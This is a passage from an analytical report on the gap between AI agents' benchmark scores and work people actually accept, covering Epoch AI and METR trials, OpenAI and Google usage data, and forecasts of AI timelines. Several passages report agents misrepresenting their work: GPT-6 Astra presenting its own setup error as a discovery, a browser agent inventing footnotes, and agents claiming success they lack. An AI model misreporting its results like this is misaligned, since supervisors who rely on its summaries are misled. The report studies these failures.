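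Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a similar trial in October, which tested slightly older models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

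Epoch AI graded the AI models' work against a rubric listing what it would require from an employee doing the same task. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if a person had submitted it (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

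A rubric score of 65% can be much further from usable work than it sounds. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently. The table shows how often it would meet all ten.

| Share of requirements met | Tasks with all ten met |
| --- | --- |
| 65% | About 1% |
| 80% | About 11% |
| 90% | About 35% |
| 95% | About 60% |
| 99% | About 90% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the share of finished tasks should still stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Hong and colleagues also warn that the models may have met the easier requirements first, in which case the remaining 35% will take more than 35% of the effort.

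The failures were mostly errors of judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, yet it produced a chart so crowded that readers would struggle to find the point. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a simple one. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

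The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff have partly automated that step. The contrast with office work is even sharper in the strategy game Slay the Spire, where Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. A run requires a long series of connected decisions, so length can't be the main thing that makes office work hard. But the game has fixed rules and ends in a clear win or loss.

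Feedback might close much of the gap, as METR suggested for code. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had tried this on a small scale in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026). He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from survey data and gave it two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all. The second and third drafts fixed some problems and introduced others, and Ho decided that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier. One article by an older model is weak evidence, but it shows that an agent can respond to comments without getting closer to a draft its supervisor would use.

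Ho's other two tasks were to rebuild an interactive economic model as a website and to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two publishing systems. Claude Code produced a working site whose numbers differed widely from the original's. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text of the article but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

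| Ho's task | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild the interactive model | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy the article to both systems | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho based the website forecast partly on METR's trend, expecting models to have a 50% time horizon of about a day by the end of 2026. By September, METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra was already about a work week. Ho thought the website would take a knowledgeable person several days, so judging by time horizon alone, models should now be able to build it. But October's trial included interactive data tools, and no model reliably met Epoch AI's standard. Those tools were different from the website, so the result doesn't settle Ho's forecast, but it suggests that predicting the time horizon trend correctly isn't enough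 to predict when a demanding user will accept the work.

Epoch AI's eleven tasks can't represent office work in general, and the few dozen people who chose them and set the standard have an unusual job and a strong house style. The standard may also be harsh. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of human changes that their projects had already accepted, so an employee's first draft might not score 100% at Epoch AI either. But an employee would get the draft back with comments and be expected to finish the job.

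### Work that only an expert can judge

Epoch AI's harder tasks are judgment tasks, meaning that only a knowledgeable person can assess the results. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included judgment tasks that matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

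The two tasks, test design and philosophy, are difficult for different reasons. A useful AI test has to measure something researchers want to know that existing tests miss, and it has to be hard to cheat on. People may discover only after running a test that it doesn't meet one of these requirements. Philosophy has no answer key, so a low score may partly mean that a model disagrees with the people who set the standard. The result on test design is probably the better guide to practical work, because METR's staff are the people who would use the tests.

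Models have nevertheless improved at designing tests. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". This improvement is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can be competent enough to pass the bar and still not be worth running. That seems plausible, since most competent research proposals by people never get funded.

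METR's June progress report (2026) had described a similar division inside AI companies. It concluded that agents were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at work that required strategic judgment or predicting what an opponent would do.

A trial by Epoch AI suggests that tasks requiring research judgment are hard for AI agents even when no human grades the results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method for AI models as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the agents had never seen. Anyone could measure how much a proposed method improved the trained model. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement from the human method, despite using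 thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Because the score didn't depend on a grader's taste, the agents' weakness must have been in choosing and developing ideas. However, the trial used only one human method for comparison, and published methods are selected for having worked.

Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". This matters for anyone who hopes to supervise agents by reading their summaries. A manager who read only the conclusion of the pilot experiment would have mistaken GPT-6 Astra's false discovery for a success. Finding the error required knowing how the experiment should have been set up.

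### Whether the gap is fixed or growing

A constant gap between test scores and usable work would only delay progress on usable work, as a constant handicap would on METR's messier tasks. If the gap grew, however, the trend in test scores would become less and less informative. To tell which is happening, we need results from successive models judged both by tests and by whether their work is usable. METR's maintainer study has the best such results.

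In that study, the models' test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than their scores from maintainers. METR calls this weak evidence of a growing gap. The standard error is 5.5 points, so a true difference of zero is unlikely but possible. Among only the models that led the benchmark at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a growing gap. The trend also varied by project, with the gap growing by 21 points a year for Sphinx and shrinking by 12 for scikit-learn.

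Even if the 9.6 points are real, test scores may not be becoming less informative. If maintainers always rejected the same proportion of passing changes, the gap in percentage points would still grow as more changes passed. The oldest model passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems and the newest on 63. If maintainers accepted half of each model's passing changes, the gap would have grown from 16 points to 33.

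The five models' results allow a rough check of two versions of a fixed discount.

| Assumption | Growth of the gap |
| --- | --- |
| Maintainers accept a constant share (about 57%) of passing changes | About 12 points a year |
| Maintainers' standard divides the odds of success by a constant (about 2.7) | About 6 points a year |
| METR's measurement | 9.6 points a year, standard error 5.5 |

Both versions fit the data, so the study gives no reason to think that the discount was growing. But their consequences differ. If maintainers keep accepting a constant 57% of passing changes, a model with a perfect test score will still produce unusable work 43% of the time. If the odds are divided by a constant, the gap closes as test scores approach 100%, so usable work is only delayed. At the average slope on METR's tasks, dividing the odds by 2.7 is like making the task about three times as long.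 If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, that would be a delay of about seven months. This conversion is rough because the slope on SWE-bench may be different.

The Remote Labor Index tests successive AI models on 240 paid projects from freelancers in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept each result. When the index appeared in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By mid-2026 the figure was still below 5%, and HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* describes it as having "barely moved".

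That description may be too pessimistic, because a small rise from a very low starting point can reflect rapid progress. Under METR's slope, an acceptance rate of 2.5% would rise in six months to about 4% at the original pace of one doubling every 207 days, and to about 6% at one doubling every four months. A result below 5% therefore fits the slower pace better, but the difference is only a few projects out of 240. Like the rubric scores, an acceptance rate this close to zero is weak evidence of how soon the work will become usable. A reading in the middle of 2027 would be much more informative, since the rate by then would be about 10% at the slower pace and 24% at the faster one.

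There is even less evidence on judgment tasks. METR's scale for test design shows improvement over a year, but ratings like "clearly below" and "borderline above" aren't numbers and can't be extrapolated. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check. Epoch AI's trials in February, October and November used different tasks or different models, so they don't yet provide a trend either. Epoch's decision to hand basic charts over to AI is still useful evidence, because it shows when a real user stopped doing one task by hand.

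Some commentators are confident that the gap is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about agents' work for their own staff. At an 80% chance of success, Naam finds that the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one for the same model, and 133 times when the comparison uses an estimate of the best horizon available on September 1. The ratio is very uncertain, since it changes fourfold with the choice of comparison. Naam also estimated the benchmark horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's index, and the staff's tasks were different from METR's. A ratio between two sets of tasks can grow because one set became harder or because staff started delegating more ambitious work. METR's maintainers avoided that problem by judging the same changes that the tests had scored, but no one has published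 a comparison of that kind for 2026 models.

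## How far agents are trusted in daily use

Naam's comparison uses records of ordinary work inside two AI companies. Such records show how much work people delegate to agents, how often people step in, and how often the agents succeed. A count of users can't show this, because a customer-service agent that answers a million people a day may still need an employee to approve every reply.

In 2025 most working agents did very little alone. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who work with agents and studied 20 cases in detail. According to Ritchie and colleagues' summary of the results, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before they needed a person, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate them. Reliability was the developers' biggest problem, and they deliberately limited what their agents could do alone.

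Ritchie and colleagues infer that these limits reflect what the agents couldn't do. This is plausible because even rare errors add up over many steps. But an agent that always stops at step 10 provides no evidence of how it would have done at step 50, so the survey can't establish whether the limits were due to weak agents or cautious designers.

### Longer requests and more agents at once

More recent figures come mostly from OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex. Its *How agents are transforming work* (2026) covers Codex users in general. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September and updated in November, covers the company's own researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the updated figures.

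| Measure | Period | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual Codex users who requested at least one task of over an hour | May 2026 | 70.2% |
| Individual Codex users who requested at least one task of over eight hours | May 2026 | 25.6% |
| Successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI in which a person intervened | About the first half of 2026 | Over half |
| Agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research teams | Mid-August 2026 | 3.1 |
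| Agent workdays per OpenAI researcher per day | October 2026 | 5.7 |

The hours in the first three rows are the time a person would need to do the work, as in METR's horizons. For the Codex users, a language model estimated these hours from a random sample of 0.1% of users. The first two rows count users who made at least one long request, whether or not the agent succeeded. They don't show how often users approved or interrupted the agent's steps.

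The intervention rate is more informative about autonomy than the amount of work people request. People now ask agents for half a day's work at once, but in most of the successful cases at OpenAI, somebody stepped in along the way. The researcher may have stepped in to rescue the agent, or just because they had changed their mind about what they wanted.

The last two rows show a limit on how closely researchers can supervise their agents. In October, agents ran for about 46 hours per researcher per day, so a researcher who did nothing but supervise for eight hours could spend about ten and a half minutes on each hour of agent work, down from 19 minutes in August. The two figures may not count researchers in quite the same way. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

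OpenAI's researchers also ask each other for less technical help than they used to. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels fell during 2026. Fewer people came to several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team ended its sessions. These declines are better evidence of trust than how long agents run, because an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful.

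### How OpenAI and Google measure success

OpenAI uses an AI agent to review its researchers' sessions and classify each task as a success or a failure. Task length is an estimate of how long the task would take a person. OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removes many tasks that require judgment and makes the agents look better.

OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report on November 18, 2026. The Rundown AI gives these success rates from the report for tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

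| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers changed what they delegated during those seven months, so better models may not explain the whole rise. The rates would go up even with the same model if researchers learned which tasks suit an agent, but they would understate the models' improvement if researchers began delegating harder tasks.

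The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model). The odds of success were 11 times as high for the checks. If success fell with task length at the rate usual for METR's tasks, a gap that large would correspond to tasks 17 times as long.

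OpenAI's researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment, and very little of what agents wrote through August was high-level planning. The researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that OpenAI asked about, but said Codex had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Google figures reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). It is hard to tell from this figure how much people did, since steering could mean anything from a short correction to hours of guidance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research but hasn't significantly accelerated the whole process.

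### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam reports that the benchmark horizon, at an 80% chance of success, is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon for the same model. The ratio for Google is 41. The benchmark horizon of the best model available on September 1, which Naam puts at 26.7 hours, is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

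OpenAI's success rates roughly support the 12-minute figure. If the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, a logistic curve through October's rates reaches a 50% success rate for tasks of about 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% for tasks of about 16 minutes.

The benchmark horizons are less direct, because Naam infers them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Horizons grow exponentially, so a small error in converting a score to a horizon can become a large error in hours.

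METR's result for GPT-6 Astra makes the ratio of 33 much more credible than 133. The model's 50% horizon was about 40 hours, and if its success curve has the same slope as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about 7 hours. The ratio of 33 implies 6.6 hours, which is very close, while 133 implies 26.7 hours, which is nearly four times too long unless some other model available on September 1 was far better than GPT-6 Astra.

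The two sides of the comparison measure different things, so even the figure of 33 doesn't show how much benchmarks exaggerate. METR's human times are for newcomers to a project. OpenAI specifies only "a human", but if its estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, its tasks will look shorter. METR found that its own maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. At that ratio, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes would take a newcomer about 1 to 3.5 hours, which would explain much of the gap.

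Naam's addendum also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that isn't there or to use data it can't open, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. At METR's usual slope, this would cut the 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to about two-thirds. Naam's ratio is therefore especially sensitive to a small share of impossible tasks because it uses the 80% horizon.

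The definition of success also affects the gap between benchmark results and daily use. Nobody interrupts an agent during a benchmark, so it can find and fix its own mistake. In daily use, a researcher who sees the same mistake may correct it immediately, and the task no longer counts as unassisted. But a maintainer would reject some of the code that passes METR's tests, so part of the gap is probably a real difference between passing a test and doing usable work.

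Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the ratio of 133, which uses the best model from any company, but not the ratio of 33, which compares each model with itself. Anthropic's published figures also measure something different, the share of the company's AI research and development work that Claude led. That share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the 26% figure.

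A large gap shouldn't be surprising, since METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. The benchmark horizons are also uncertain at the long end, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in Time Horizon 1.1.

### A fixed delay or a growing gap

By the formula used for computer use, a constant ratio of 33 means a delay of about 5.0 doublings, and a ratio of 41 means about 5.4. If horizons double every 3.6 months, internal work would reach today's benchmark horizons in 18 to 19 months. A forecaster who ignored the gap would be wrong by that much, which is small compared with many of the errors in forecasts about driverless cars.

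Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Applying the same curve as before to the success rates for March and October gives a rough check.

| Chance of success | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | About 5 months |
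| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

This agrees with Naam at the 80% success rate, but at 50% the internal horizon grew only somewhat more slowly than METR's. Agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the curve flattened and the 80% point hardly moved.

The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in the results, because neither group of tasks had a success rate near 80%. If agents had completed 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper, and the 80% horizon would have more than doubled to 36 minutes even though the agents had done worse. Success rates on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence about reliability.

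Raising a 12-minute horizon 33-fold would take about two years if it doubled every 5 months, and nearly eight years if it doubled every 19. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, are not enough to tell which rate is closer. Agents at OpenAI seem to be completing long tasks more often, at close to the benchmark pace, but it is unclear whether they are becoming dependable on short ones.

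### Measured effects on productivity

An agent's success rate does not determine whether it saves its user time. Between February and June 2025, METR measured how AI affected the time experienced open-source developers took to complete tasks. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

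METR began a larger trial that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged people too.

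The tasks the developers withheld could change the result a lot. Suppose a developer withholds a fifth of the work, on which AI would halve the time, and AI saves 4% of the time on the rest. The trial would show a saving of 4%, but the saving across all the work would be about 13%.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the effect had grown since early 2025.

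A pilot from November 2026 avoids the main problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model fine-tuning script. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

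The design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, or how often people would choose to work on such a task. The task was also easy to score by timing a script. But the method could track progress from one model to the next, which METR's earlier trials can no longer do well.

Other estimates use a whole company's output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents have therefore more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Suppose, for example, that research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code would then double output, but if half of the new code were padding, output would be only about 1.6 times as high as before. METR's maintainers often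 rejected AI changes for being long-winded, so Kwa's assumption about code quality is weak.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined results instead of activity. According to The Rundown AI, it found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, but the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

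Faster work isn't always more valuable. In a survey design from May, METR (2026) separates speed (how much less time a task takes) from value (what a worker's team or managers would want). An engineer who uses an agent to build a chart in ten minutes instead of a day has saved a lot of time but added very little value if nobody needed the chart. OpenAI's researchers seem to value their agents highly. The median respondent in a survey of 101 of them would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

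### What keeps people involved

Limited ability is one reason agents are not trusted more, especially in work like the staff tasks that Epoch AI gave them. Agents also often fail to notice that something has gone wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

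In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A person who glanced at the run early on would have seen the problem. The sample includes only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, but it suggests that an early check is more useful than a careful review at the end.

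Irreversible harm is a separate obstacle to trust, because even a capable agent can cause it. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. Restoring an agent doesn't unsend its messages, and an agent that restarts from an earlier point may make the same payment twice.

Even when errors are harmless, whether delegation is worthwhile depends on checking time. Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and checking takes *c* hours. If the person redoes every failed task, the expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so delegating saves time whenever *c* is less than *pT*. For a three-hour task and October's 46% success rate, delegating saves time if checking takes less than about 83 minutes, so researchers may sensibly delegate tasks that agents usually fail.

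If the checker misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes 20 hours to repair, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 28 minutes. Mistakes that take longer to repair therefore call for more careful checking but leave less time for it.

Better models produce more work to check, so checking can become a larger share of the job. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Many of the results came with formal proofs, which a computer can check, but most office work has no equivalent.

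There is less direct evidence about liability. Anthropic has described Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the repair. The engineer's approval may add little technical judgment, but it makes clear who is responsible if the repair fails. Companies may keep such approvals long after agents become more accurate than the people giving them, so a forecast of when agents will work without approval could be too early if it is based only on ability.

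Habit also delayed the use of agents, but only briefly at OpenAI. Through August 2025, months after it became available, Codex accounted for less than 10% of the average employee's AI use, measured in tokens. By June 2026 it accounted for more than 85% of output tokens, and the legal and recruiting teams had switched faster than the engineers. Employees of the company that makes the product are not typical users, but METR's developers also went from working without AI to refusing to work without it within about a year. Habit may now increase reliance on agents, because someone who has seen an agent succeed fifty times will probably check the next result less carefully, even if the next task is harder.

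## Forecasts about AI agents and the comparison with driving

Nearly all the dates that company leaders gave for driverless cars were too early. Forecasts about AI agents have a more mixed record. In 2025 and 2026, people who forecast results on checkable software tasks mostly underestimated agents, while people who expected agents to take over ordinary work mostly overestimated them.

### Two forecasts of the 2026 software horizon

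Ajeya Cotra has made two forecasts of the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026. On January 14, her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. At the time, the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Continuing at that rate would give slightly under 20 hours by December, and Cotra added a few hours in case the recent trend was faster.

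On March 5, after METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours, with ten months of the year remaining. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

According to Faisal, METR's November result for GPT-6 Astra was a time horizon of about a work week, which is roughly 40 hours. That is at the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of her March guess. But GPT-6 Astra was available by September, and one more doubling by the end of December would bring the horizon to about 80 hours.

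| Horizon at the end of 2026 | January median of 24 hours | March guess, taken as 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 hours | 0.7 doublings too low | 1.3 doublings too high |
| 80 hours | 1.7 doublings too low | 0.3 doublings too high |

The March guess will be closer if the year-end horizon is above about 49 hours, the geometric mean of 24 and 100. Measurement problems are large enough to affect this comparison. METR tentatively estimated in March that correcting errors in the human times would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, which would turn 40 hours into 28. Counting failed human attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, would instead raise 40 hours to between 51 and 59.

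Cotra's January range was probably too narrow. If her percentiles came from a lognormal distribution, she gave a horizon of 80 hours or more about a 1 in 40 chance. She also relied heavily on the long-run trend. That same month, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every four months for models since 2024. At that rate, a horizon of five hours in November 2025 would have grown to about 47 hours by the end of 2026.

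### Agents in ordinary jobs

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) still collects news relevant to both predictions.

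Altman said only that the change might happen, so his forecast can't strictly be proved wrong. But most companies saw no such change in 2025, when most of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey still needed human intervention within ten steps. It came in 2026 and was most visible at companies like his own.

Amodei's forecast was also early for the industry as a whole. Even where it has partly come true, as at Google, the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of autonomy, because people still steer or contribute to most changes. AI Forecast Ledger also links to a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human reviewers couldn't keep up.

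### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its dates both later and earlier. It is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ because a long tail of late dates pulls the median past the most likely year.

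In February 2026 the group scored the scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario had the takeoff starting at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that stretch takes 32 months, which moves the start of the takeoff to late 2027 and its end to mid-2029. By July newer data had raised the estimate to about 75%, which would put the start at about August 2027.

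The group's forecasts use two milestones. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, when the company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
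| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Daniel Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors: likely during 2027 |

The April change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Until then the group had mainly used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would have to be. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without its engineers, or even whether any finite horizon would. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend will bend upwards, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously.

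They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the uplift minus 1. An increase in uplift from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling, because the tracked value goes from 0.5 to 1. This measure is closer to the milestone than a benchmark score is, but it depends on engineers judging their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them slower.

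### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The change in November followed METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them.

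The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, though other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. The estimate is lower when other developers' models are included, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

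Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment. METR received no compensation beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace requires making the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast.

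1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If algorithms supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supplied two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold acceleration needs four to nine times as much labor.
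3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the speed-up needed by now is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The closeness of this figure to the required speed-up of about ten is less significant than it looks, because people misjudge their own speed and each step of the argument could be far off. For example, if labor matters less than experiments, the required speed-up is far above ten.

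Several specialists had expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Yet six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Forecasters may have discounted that estimate because AI companies gain from sounding close to a breakthrough.

### The November forecasts

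In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's findings into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

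| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (skill at choosing and designing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research work AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

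They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All these dates are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most use data from one company, and much of that data is employees' estimates of their own productivity. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they couldn't work out why their earlier model had been wrong.

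METR's estimate might also be too high. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times and AI accounts for 80% of it, the speed-up from AI is about 1.2 times, which is what Greenblatt expected. When an event that was given less than a 4% chance appears to happen, forecasters should doubt both the forecasting model and the measurement.

The larger uncertainty is about judgment. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. It found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to excel at this work and at judgment tasks such as designing AI tests, where models also fell short in METR's November update.

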